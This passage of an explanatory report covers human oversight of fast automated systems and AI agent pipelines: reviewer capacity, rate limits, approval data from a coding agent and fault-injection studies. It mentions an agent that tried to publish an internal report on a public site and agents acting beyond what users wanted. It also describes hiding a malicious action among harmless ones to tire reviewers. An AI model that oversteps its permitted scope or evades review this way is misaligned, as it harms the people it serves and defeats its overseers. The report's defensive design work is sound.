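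Finally, staff have to repair problems faster than new ones appear. Suppose schedulers can repair 100 broken crew assignments an hour, and flying the full schedule breaks another 90 an hour. Each unrepaired assignment also breaks another one every 40 hours on average, because a missing crew disrupts later flights.

| Schedule | Backlog | New problems from flying | New problems from backlog | Repairs | Change per hour |
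|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2,000 | 90 | 50 | 100 | +40 |
| Cut by two-thirds | 2,000 | 30 | 50 | 100 | −20 |
| Cut by two-thirds | 3,000 | 30 | 75 | 100 | +5 |

With a backlog of 2,000, cutting the schedule by two-thirds lets the schedulers clear it in about 50 hours. If the airline keeps flying the full schedule for another 16 hours, the backlog passes 2,800 and the same cut is no longer enough to clear it. The airline would then have to cancel more flights or find more schedulers. Computer services can similarly stay overloaded after the original fault is gone.

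These numbers are invented, but an operator can measure the real ones. If new problems have outnumbered repairs for several hours, waiting will probably make the eventual cut larger. Southwest now has a dashboard with set criteria for escalating a disruption, and about 100 extra employees trained to help crew schedulers.

### Cancelling and delaying on purpose

When an airline cancels a flight a day ahead, its crew and aircraft can stay where they are or be reassigned. Cancelling 20 minutes before departure strands people at the airport, uses up some of the crew's duty time and disrupts plans that already included the flight. St. George argued that cancelling 200 flights before a storm and 100 as it ends is better than cancelling 600 to 800 during the recovery.

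Recovery also depends on which flights an airline cancels. Murray complained that Southwest's reset "cut with an axe" because it cancelled flights that the airline's systems showed as lacking crews, when nearly all of them had both pilots assigned. These cancellations separated more crews from their aircraft. Jordan said the airline also had to keep enough flights running to bring in crews from their bases. The reset worked despite the inaccurate crew records, but Southwest might have cancelled fewer flights with accurate ones.

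Hub airlines can cancel flights more easily because cancelling a complete round trip from the hub leaves the aircraft and crew where the next flight needs them. De Bruin and colleagues' software cancels only these round trips. Southwest has fewer of them because its aircraft and crews move from city to city. But Jordan said this kind of network helps recovery because fewer passengers depend on connections.

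Air traffic controllers can also slow the flow of flights. In a US ground delay programme, they hold flights at their departure airports when the destination can't handle the planned number of arrivals. Each flight gets a later slot, so it waits on the ground instead of circling and burning fuel.

Suppose an airport expects 50 arrivals an hour and can normally handle 60, but fog reduces its capacity to 30 for two hours. When the fog clears, 40 flights are late. The airport can catch up by 10 flights an hour, so the delays last another four hours. The programme makes arrival times predictable enough for airlines to replan around them, though it doesn't remove the waiting. De Bruin and colleagues describe a model by Brunner (2014) that rescheduled the 71 flights in one such programme within seconds, taking passenger and crew connections into account.

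Holding flights can also waste capacity. If the fog clears an hour early, aircraft still waiting at distant airports can't arrive in time to use the newly available slots.

### What slack costs

Slack between flights takes up time that an airline could use to sell more flights. If 100 aircraft each make six flights a day, with five stops in between, adding 15 minutes to every stop takes up 125 hours of aircraft time a day. If a flight and the stop after it take two and a half hours, that is enough time for 50 more flights, or about 8% of the schedule.

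Spare crews also cost money on days when nobody needs them. At the Senate hearing, Paul Hudson of the passenger group Flyers' Rights said the US government sets no minimum for reserve staff or equipment, and some airlines schedule more flights than they can operate even on a perfect day. He wanted a minimum standard, but a single figure for every airline could be wasteful because the need for reserves depends on the weather, the airline's network and how quickly it can reassign crews.

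An airline can also reduce delays by moving the slack it already has to earlier stops. In the example of the aircraft that leaves 60 minutes late, four stops with 15 minutes of slack each lead to 150 minutes of total delay. If the airline moves all of that slack to the first two stops, the aircraft leaves 60 minutes late, then 30, then on time, and the total falls to 90 minutes. But a delay that begins in the afternoon would then last for the rest of the day, because the later stops would have no slack.

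## Placing human decisions where they can still change the outcome

Southwest's managers had time to restore their schedule by cutting flights because the disruption lasted for days. Nobody could have made a similar decision in the 24 seconds it took Spain's grid to collapse after the first overvoltage trip. An approval button or an emergency stop gives a person control only if they can use it before most of the harm happens.

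### Four tests of meaningful oversight

Oversight is meaningful if the person responsible has:

- time to respond before most of the harm occurs;
- information that shows what the system is doing and what may be wrong;
- authority to stop or change it;
- a safe action to take, meaning one that won't make matters worse.

Oversight that fails even one of these tests is useless. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes and full authority over their own router, but they had little usable information, and they spread the fault by removing the new code from seven healthy servers. AWS's engineers knew that their database was working again, but they had no established procedure for reviving the dependent system that had collapsed. A reviewer's authority can also exist only on paper, because a reviewer who is blamed for every delay and never for a bad approval will learn to approve.

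Asking reviewers whether they are paying attention is a poor way to find out. In a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that oversight often lapsed without the user noticing. An operator learns more by planting a harmless fault and timing the response.

### How long a response takes

Response time consists of noticing the fault, understanding it, deciding what to do, and waiting for the decision to take effect. In Google's outage of June 2025, engineers found the cause within ten minutes but needed up to 40 minutes to switch off the faulty code everywhere. An operator who measured only how fast staff answered the alert would have badly underestimated the total.

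| Cascade | Duration | What a person could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the Iberian grid, 2025 | 24 seconds | Nothing useful |
| Steep fall in the flash crash, 2010 | About four and a half minutes | Use a stop prepared in advance |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 45 minutes | Find the fault and stop the router, given clear alerts |
| Southwest Airlines, 2022 | Nearly two weeks | Consult others and replan |

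*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes similar distinctions for factories and power plants. Operators can shut a process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A fault that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concludes that they should not build the process. For faults in between, operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until they can do it without deliberating.

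Someone who has not been following the system takes longer to understand it. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer woken by an alarm at 3 a.m. has had no such preparation.

### The fastest rate a person can oversee

A rate limit can keep the damage tolerable until somebody responds. Suppose a faulty system takes r actions a second, each wrong action costs c, and a person needs T seconds to stop it. In the worst case every action is wrong, and the loss is c × r × T. If the organisation can tolerate a loss of L, the highest acceptable rate is

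r = L / (c × T)

Suppose an agent issues refunds of $200 each (c), the loss limit (L) is $240,000, and a person takes 600 seconds (T) to respond. The agent may then issue 240,000 ÷ (200 × 600) = 2 refunds a second. If the response takes 40 minutes at night, the limit drops to one refund every two seconds. A token bucket that holds 100 tokens would let the agent issue 100 refunds at once, so with the 600-second response, the refill rate would have to be about 1.8 tokens a second.

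The formula holds only if losses simply add up. If other systems react to each wrong action, c must include the harm those reactions cause. A loop gain of 0.8 multiplies the effect by five, which would cut the limit from 2 actions a second to 0.4. The formula also holds only if the stop reaches actions already in a queue. T must be a realistic slow response time, because an average would be too short about half the time.

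Its most awkward assumption is that somebody can put a price on the harm, when some harms, such as a leaked medical record, have no agreed price. And if one mistake could cost more than L, no useful rate is low enough, so a person or a system has to check that action before it happens.

The formula can also show that people would respond too slowly at the speed a business needs. Knight lost about $115 per trade. If people took 45 minutes to respond and the firm could tolerate a loss of $2 million, its router could have made only about six trades a second. It averaged nearly 1,500, which would have given a person 12 seconds to stop it before the loss passed $2 million. A firm that handled a tenth of US share trading could not have operated at six trades a second, so it needed a limit that blocked orders automatically.

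### How many decisions a reviewer can make

At 30 seconds a decision, one reviewer can handle 120 requests an hour. A pipeline that produces 600 an hour needs five reviewers who never pause. Adding a sixth would give each reviewer only six spare seconds per decision.

Queues form well before reviewers reach full capacity. If requests arrive at random and one reviewer's decisions vary in length around an average of 30 seconds, standard queueing theory predicts that requests will wait an average of 30 seconds for review at 60 requests an hour, four and a half minutes at 108, and nine and a half minutes at 114.

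*SARC* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, requires the operator to state how long each kind of action remains reversible. If a reviewer doesn't answer within that time, the system refuses the action by default. *SARC* calls escalation without a time limit "deferred autonomy" rather than human oversight. Refusal is a sensible default for a payment, but a hospital that reorders medicine automatically may need a different one.

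Reviewers also tire. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a guard program scores 125 actions by a coding agent and decides which to send to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After a set number of reviews, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if all go to review |
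|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was less safe in each case, because routine requests used up the attention that dangerous ones needed. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action behind harmless ones. When the reviewer could handle 25 reviews and the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

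The simulation shows how too much review could backfire, but its results depend on how quickly Turan assumed reviewers tire, and real reviewers may tire at a different rate. Also, two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, a far larger share than in ordinary work.

Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model play three different characters and judge the same 125 actions as each one. The pragmatic character called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. An operator therefore has to decide which risks are acceptable before asking reviewers to flag dangerous actions.

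### Why attentive people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. People may follow its bad advice, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms and attached deliberately wrong AI advice to 12 of 40 cases. With wrong advice, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' share fell less sharply, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

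The effect is sometimes smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. AI advice changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times for the better and 38 times for the worse. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, including those with correct advice, so this figure is not comparable with the mammogram results. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

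Training or background may also matter. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations from an AI increased people's over-reliance on it, though they helped when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. A refund reviewer, for instance, could enter an amount before seeing the agent's figure. This takes longer, so it suits a few important decisions better than hundreds of small ones.

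Watching a system that rarely fails is harder still. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms help, but too many flashing lights confuse operators. Making operators write down readings doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean.

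Automation also removes the practice that operators need in an emergency. Skills fade without use, so someone who has monitored a machine for years may have become a beginner at controlling it. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training. Reid and colleagues raise the same concern about people who oversee AI agents.

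### How carefully people review coding agents

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve each command or file change by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97% by August 2026. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, which suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones.

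Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This supports Turan's assumption that reviewers get worse, although few of these testers rejected the command even early on.

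An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected only six that the classifier would have allowed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, so adding a person who habitually approves commands would have helped very little.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers let it run longer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands, and he asks for more independent evidence.

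The classifier may do worse on the mistakes agents make in real work. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

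### Where people should decide

Prior approval makes the most sense for actions that nobody can undo. Stopping an agent after it has sent money to a thief does not bring the money back. People may also know things the agent doesn't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists context, preferences and expertise among what people contribute.

The number of such approvals may be manageable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, a pipeline that takes 10,000 actions a day would need 80 approvals, or 40 minutes of work at 30 seconds each. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions. Nearly half of them were in software engineering, so a pipeline that sends payments could need far more approvals.

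Approving a plan reduces the number of decisions further, but the agent may depart from the plan when something fails. When an agent at Anthropic could not upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore combines a preview of the plan with confirmation of any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope.

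Supporters of supervision would let the agent work while a person watches and intervenes. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move towards this. They let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that real monitoring can protect people better than perfunctory approval. But the interruption figures don't show whether users stepped in at the right moments, and nobody can watch attentively all day. Agents can help by asking questions when they are uncertain, but an agent that has accepted a false claim may not be uncertain enough to ask.

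When harm spreads faster than people can respond, an automatic halt with a human restart is more realistic. The software stops the activity, which gives a person time to find the cause. Claude Code similarly hands control back to the user after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that keeping a human in the loop for everything agents do "is unlikely to be realistic", and that finance may need more sophisticated governance and accountability. Her statement leaves room for human approval of some actions. Automatic halts don't suit systems that are dangerous to stop, such as Bainbridge's example of an aircraft in flight.

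A fourth approach is for people to set limits in advance and review a sample of the results. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight that only reacts to agents reaches structural limits, so people need to exercise some control beforehand. They can then decide, without time pressure, how much an agent may spend and what it may delete.

Sampling is good at finding common errors. If 1% of actions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If one action in 10,000 is wrong, the chance is only 3%, so limits have to contain the rare disasters that sampling will usually miss.

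Reviewers can find more dangerous actions by concentrating on suspicious cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that giving every action equal review leaves less attention for each. Suppose 10 of 10,000 daily actions are dangerous, and a classifier catches 83% of them while wrongly flagging 0.4% of the rest, as Anthropic's classifier did in its earlier tests. Reviewers would see about 48 cases, eight of them dangerous. At 30 seconds per case, they would finish in 24 minutes, compared with 83 hours for all 10,000 actions.

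These approaches suit different actions, so most pipelines will need more than one. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger controls where the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, or the agent has wide freedom to choose its tools. The choice of controls also depends on how quickly harm would occur.

| Type of action | Where a person should decide |
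|---|---|
| Irreversible, and one mistake could exceed the tolerable loss | Before the action |
| Reversible, with harm that builds up slowly | During the work, with power to interrupt |
| Able to cause serious harm faster than people can respond | When setting the limits, and before any restart |
| Frequent, cheap and reversible | When setting the limits, and in sampled reviews |

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

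Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Many agent pipelines will fall outside both groups.

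The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
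- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it.

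Together, the two articles directly address information, authority and a safe action, but they cover time in much less detail. Article 14 sets no maximum response time, rate limit or number of reviewers, and it does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some law enforcement and border uses may be exempt.

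A provider cannot avoid these rules by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

Legal scholars disagree about how well Article 14 suits agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises it for assuming that people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that limits set in advance are compatible with the article, and may be necessary if reacting to agents is not effective enough. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to put the requirements into practice.

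Until there is firmer guidance, designers have to decide for themselves what makes oversight effective. A provider would struggle to call a stop button effective if it took 40 minutes to halt a payment system that could lose an intolerable sum in five minutes.

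## Designing and testing the limits of an agent pipeline

A hypothetical airline runs five AI agents. The first detects disruption from an outside data feed, the second replans flights, the third reassigns crews, the fourth rebooks passengers and the fifth pays refunds. A storm cancels 40 flights with 6,000 passengers, but the feed has a fault and reports 400 cancellations affecting 60,000 passengers.

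The other 360 flights can still operate. If the agents act on the feed, they will start moving 54,000 people off those flights and refunding some.

### A higher limit for confirmed cancellations

Suppose the rebooking agent takes passengers in random order and staff stop it after ten minutes. At 50 rebookings a second, it makes 30,000, of which about 27,000 are mistakes. At 2 a second, it makes 1,200, of which 1,080 are mistakes. The formula r = L / (c × T) gives a rate of 2 a second if the airline can tolerate 1,200 mistaken rebookings.

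When the feed is right, the low limit makes rebooking the 6,000 stranded passengers take 50 minutes instead of two, and other travellers may buy the empty seats in the meantime.

A higher limit for confirmed cancellations removes most of that delay. Suppose a controller in the airline's operations centre confirms the 40 real cancellations within five minutes. The agent can then rebook those passengers at up to 50 a second, while the limit for everyone else stays at 2.

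| Limit | Rebookings in ten minutes, faulty feed | Mistakes among them | Time to rebook 6,000, correct feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 a second | 30,000 | 27,000 | 2 minutes |
| 2 a second | 1,200 | 1,080 | 50 minutes |
| 2 a second, or 50 if confirmed | 7,140 | 1,140 | 7 minutes |

The combined limit allows 60 more mistakes than the flat limit of 2 a second because, once the agent has rebooked the real cancellations, everyone left in the slow queue is there by mistake.

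The confirmation has to be independent of the feed. If the airline's flight record copies the feed automatically, it will confirm all 400 cancellations and the higher limit will apply to everyone. The higher limit should also have a total equal to the number of passengers booked on the confirmed flights.

Keeping the slower limit above zero would still help some passengers when a control centre falls behind in a big storm, as Southwest's did. An airline that could always confirm cancellations quickly might set that limit to zero.

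### Where to put the interrupt points

Interrupt points add delay, so the airline should use them at the five places in this pipeline where a short wait can prevent a lot of damage.

Errors are easiest to catch in the feed, where outside data enters. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), an error gains authority each time an agent relays it. Snyk's training lesson *Cascading Failures* gives an invented example in which a data feed reports computer use in the wrong units. One agent plans cuts in capacity, another makes them, a third finds no rule against them and a fourth sees fewer alerts. The service collapses even though each agent does its job correctly. A format check would not catch such an error, because 400 and 40 are both valid numbers, but the airline can compare its feed with its own flight record and with aircraft positions.

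When the detection agent sends its list to the replanning agent, that one message triggers thousands of actions. One decision by a person at this point can replace thousands later. Snyk recommends showing reviewers the assumption behind a change and how much of the system it affects, so the manager should see that the feed lists 400 cancelled flights, that the airline's record lists 40, and that approval would move 60,000 people.

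The rebooking and crew agents draw on the same free seats, because crews often travel as passengers to reach their next flight. If 9,000 seats were free over the next two days, 50 rebookings a second would fill them in three minutes, and only about 900 would go to people whose flights had really been cancelled. Crews could then miss the flights they were due to work, causing more cancellations, so the airline should reserve some seats for them.

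Refunds need an interrupt point because the airline may never get the money back. A mistaken rebooking is easier to reverse, as long as the agent keeps the passenger's old booking until the airline confirms the cancellation. Keeping the old booking does no harm if the flight really is cancelled.

The last interrupt point is at restart, when thousands of waiting tasks may be out of date. The agents may also have saved the false list. In Snyk's example, the planning agent has recorded the cuts as a success, so it would propose them again after staff restored the computers. Staff need to know the source of each saved conclusion so they can remove the false ones.

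| Interrupt point | Measured signal | Automatic action | Person responsible | Safe state for half-finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Reported cancellations missing from the airline's record | Hold the unmatched flights and pass on the rest | Operations controller | Flights stay scheduled and passengers receive no message |
| List sent for replanning | Number of passengers affected | Above 8,000, release only confirmed flights | Duty manager | The new plan stays a draft |
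| Shared seats | Free seats and the booking system's response time | Slow rebooking, then stop it when only the crew reserve is left | Reservations manager | Old bookings stay valid and unused seat holds expire |
| Refunds | Refund total compared with fares on confirmed cancelled flights | Hold refunds that have no confirmed cancellation | Finance officer | Unsent refunds wait, and staff ask the payment company about unclear ones |
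| Restart | Size of the queue, and mismatches between agents' records and the booking system | Release small batches and stop if the queue grows | Incident leader | Expired tasks go back for a new decision |

The 8,000 threshold lets this storm through and stops the faulty list. A real airline would choose the figure from its past disruptions.

Where possible, the automatic action should slow or redirect work before stopping it. Microsoft describes a cost-control system that first changes an agent's next call, for example by using a cheaper model. It halts the run only as a last resort, because halting a legitimate run causes the outage the operator wanted to avoid.

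### Finding out what an interrupted agent did

The table assumes that staff can tell which actions finished. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how well software can do this. Xu fed 96 stored model responses to a program that carries out agents' actions on a test database, then injected ten types of fault. One was a crash after an action took effect but before the program recorded it. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux.

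The full version of the program rejected actions without valid permission, gave every action a unique reference number, and recorded each action before starting it. After a crash, it checked the database to find out what had happened. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, it never carried out an action twice, while each of the three simpler versions did so 117 times.

When Xu kept the reference number but stopped the program from querying the database, no action happened twice, but after each of the 100 crashes the program could not determine whether the action had happened at all. At the airline, that could mean 100 passengers who may or may not have received a refund.

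With full protection, the program could handle about a seventh as many actions as the simplest version. It also did not mark an action as finished without stored evidence, so when Xu made the evidence storage fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. These drawbacks are reasonable to accept for refunds but harder to justify for seat searches, which change nothing. The permission check blocked all 100 unauthorised actions, and the simplest version that included it was no slower than the one without it.

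These results come from one machine and a database that recognised the reference numbers. A payment company that ignored the reference numbers could still pay twice. Zero repeats in 200 trials is compatible with a true repeat rate of up to about 1.5%, or more if the trials were too alike. The 96 responses contained only 42 different proposed actions.

### What happened when researchers planted faults

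Other 2026 studies planted faults in whole teams of agents. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 types of fault on three teams. MetaGPT, which writes software in a fixed sequence of steps, attempted 164 tasks. Table-Critic, which has a judge that sends doubtful answers back for correction, answered 400 questions about tables. Camel, a pair of agents, attempted 251 online shopping tasks. Each team ran once with GPT-5 and once with DeepSeek-V3.

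The researchers introduced faults by changing agents' instructions, rewriting their outputs or misdirecting their messages. They then took the tasks a team normally completes and measured what share it could still complete with the fault.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Order to trust another agent unconditionally | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Confused roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
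| A plan that cannot work | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | Over 93% | Not tested |

The judge in Table-Critic helped a great deal until it was instructed to accept everything. GPT-5 usually followed that instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it. But GPT-5 did better with false information in MetaGPT, completing 45% of tasks compared with 23% for DeepSeek-V3, so weaker models are not safer in general. The judge's failure is a reason for the airline to enforce the refund check in separate software that no instruction to an agent can switch off.

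The high score for message faults in Jia and colleagues' test covers only messages that kept their content, and MetaGPT has fixed rules that filter out duplicates. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested lost and corrupted messages, with far worse results. They ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks. The planted faults took effect in 15,882 runs, and about 80% of those runs failed.

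Among the failures with complete records, 21% produced no immediate warning, and the figure rose to 76% when part of a message's content was missing. At the airline, such a message might be perfectly formatted but list only 25 of the 40 cancelled flights, and the passengers on the other 15 would get no help. If the message also gave the totals, 40 flights and 6,000 passengers, the next agent's software could detect that flights were missing.

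When there were faults, Zhou and colleagues' "flat" teams succeeded 53% of the time, compared with about 3% for both sequential and hierarchical teams. Most of the advantage came when one agent handed evidence to another for a final check or decision. In the flat layout, that evidence could still arrive by another route. Switching to the flat layout rescued 19–27% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%.

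However, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* found that a hierarchical layout was the most resilient of three, with a performance drop of 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the others. That study put mistakes into agents' answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues interfered with the messages between agents, so the best layout may depend on the fault. A designer should ask whether the final check can get its evidence independently. For example, the airline's refund check should read the flight record directly instead of relying on the rebooking agent's summary.

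Adding agents is not a dependable safeguard either. *MASIF* (2026) classified how teams dealt with errors partway through a task. Agents corrected their own errors in 20.3% of cases, a coordinating agent stepped in for 9.8%, and a peer agent repaired only 1.4%. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compared single agents with teams in customer service, including airline tasks. It detected no difference in how often single agents and teams wrongly altered records, but teams more often failed by not acting.

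More self-criticism does not necessarily help agents recover from faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents under simulated production faults. Agents with a simple cycle of reasoning and acting recovered from 80.9% of faults, compared with 67.3% for agents that also reflected on their mistakes (reported in tianpan.co, 2026).

### Testing the airline's limits

The airline should first test its pipeline in a copy connected to simulated booking and payment systems. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an open tool that could help. It plants faults in messages, model calls and tool calls, and records matching runs with and without each fault. Users have to compare the records themselves.

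1. Replay past disruptions. The airline runs the pipeline on records of real storms and counts how often each limit would have stopped legitimate work. Replays can't show how passengers would have responded to a different plan, and the records may contain few faulty feeds.
2. Inject faults at every handoff. Testers multiply the number of cancellations by ten, remove part of a list, send it twice, and stop the refund agent just after a payment. They should also present some false claims as company policy, because agents accept those more readily. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* suggests replaying failures from earlier trials too.
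3. Overload the shared services. Testers slow the booking system and let thousands of seat holds expire together. They then remove the cause and check whether the queue clears without help.
4. Rehearse a halt and restart. Staff stop the pipeline halfway through the rebooking, compare the agents' records with the booking system, and count passengers who have two bookings or none. They then restart in batches.
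5. Time the people. The airline plants a harmless fault without warning, on night shifts as well as during the day, and measures the time until the mistaken actions stop.

Tests should check more than whether the agent finished the task. tianpan.co suggests checking whether the agent acknowledged the fault, retried sensibly, invented missing data or silently skipped a step. Testers also need to repeat each fault because an agent's behavior varies from run to run. A limit that holds in 30 out of 30 trials could still fail about one time in ten.

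The timing test may change the speed limit. Suppose ten drills take 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 22 minutes. At 2 rebookings a second, the agent would make about 1,200 rebookings in the average time of about ten minutes, but 2,640 in the slowest drill before staff stopped it. Keeping the total at 1,200 in the slowest drill would require a limit of about 0.9 a second for unconfirmed cancellations.

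### Published guidance, and how much of it anyone has tested

Reid and colleagues' 2026 framework sorts deployments into three tiers by who governs the agents. In the first tier, one organisation governs them all. In the second, several organisations share a set of rules. In the third, agents interact in an open environment with no central authority. The framework lists possible controls for each tier without prescribing any, because the right choice depends on how the agents are used.

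The airline could belong to all three tiers. Its own five agents are in the first tier. If they buy seats from a partner airline's agent under a joint agreement, they enter the second. If a passenger's personal AI assistant asks for a new flight, the system extends into the third. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may overlook this last case and think they govern the whole system. The airline can pause its own agents but not its passengers' assistants. If 1,000 assistants each retry every five seconds, they send 200 requests a second, so the airline also needs to limit the rate of requests where they enter its system.

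The framework recommends structured handoffs for agents under one organisation, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. It also suggests checking for anomalies at each handoff and saving earlier states so operators can restore them. At the airline, structured fields would expose a missing departure airport but not a false number of cancellations. Restoring an earlier state would recover a draft flight plan but could not unsend a message to a passenger.

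In December 2025, the software security organisation OWASP published a list of the ten most critical security risks for AI agents, which it says more than 100 experts helped to develop (OWASP, 2025). The entry on cascading failures covers defects that spread between agents. SC Media lists the warning symptoms of these failures as rapid spread, spread between customers who share a system, and feedback.

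In *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*, Velida quotes the entry's ten guidelines, which are more specific than the framework. They include quotas, a circuit breaker between the agent that plans and the one that acts, and human review of high-risk outputs. Before giving agents more freedom, operators should replay the previous week's actions in an isolated copy of the system and check that any damage stays within set limits.

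Velida applied some of these guidelines to a small health-data assistant and estimated that a circuit breaker and limited retries would cut the cost of one fault from about $2 to $0.01. These figures come from a worked example, not measurements. Velida left out the replay test because it would cost too much for a side project.

Direct evidence from AI agents supports only some of the common recommendations. One of the better supported is to check the final result against the original task. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026), a research review, reports that this check brought a 15.6% improvement in a study of agent failures.

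| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Record actions and ask the receiving system after a crash | Tested by Xu on one machine |
| Give the final check a separate route to the evidence | Tested by Zhou and colleagues under message faults |
| Block doubtful claims between agents | Tested by Xie and colleagues on six agent frameworks |
| Check the result against the original task | Tested on teams of agents |
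| Ask people to approve risky actions | Tested with a coding agent, where most people approved a planted dangerous command |
| Limit rates and total spending | Carried over mainly from cloud computing and trading |
| Halt automatically and restart in stages | Carried over from markets, electricity grids and cloud computing |
| Replay past actions before loosening a limit | Carried over from software testing |
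| Remove false conclusions from agents' memory | Reasoned from invented cases |

It is reasonable to borrow a control from another field when the mechanism is the same. A rate limit caps the number of rebookings whether an AI model or ordinary software requests them. The analogy is weaker for restarts, because a server usually retains nothing from a failed request, while an agent may retain a false conclusion or look for another way to finish the task.

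Reid and colleagues reported in 2025 that the governance of such systems had no established standards or mature practices. In April 2026, the research review listed gates, recovery procedures and long-term failure data as still missing. Operators who follow published guidance therefore still need to test it on their own pipelines.

### Signs that the limits are failing

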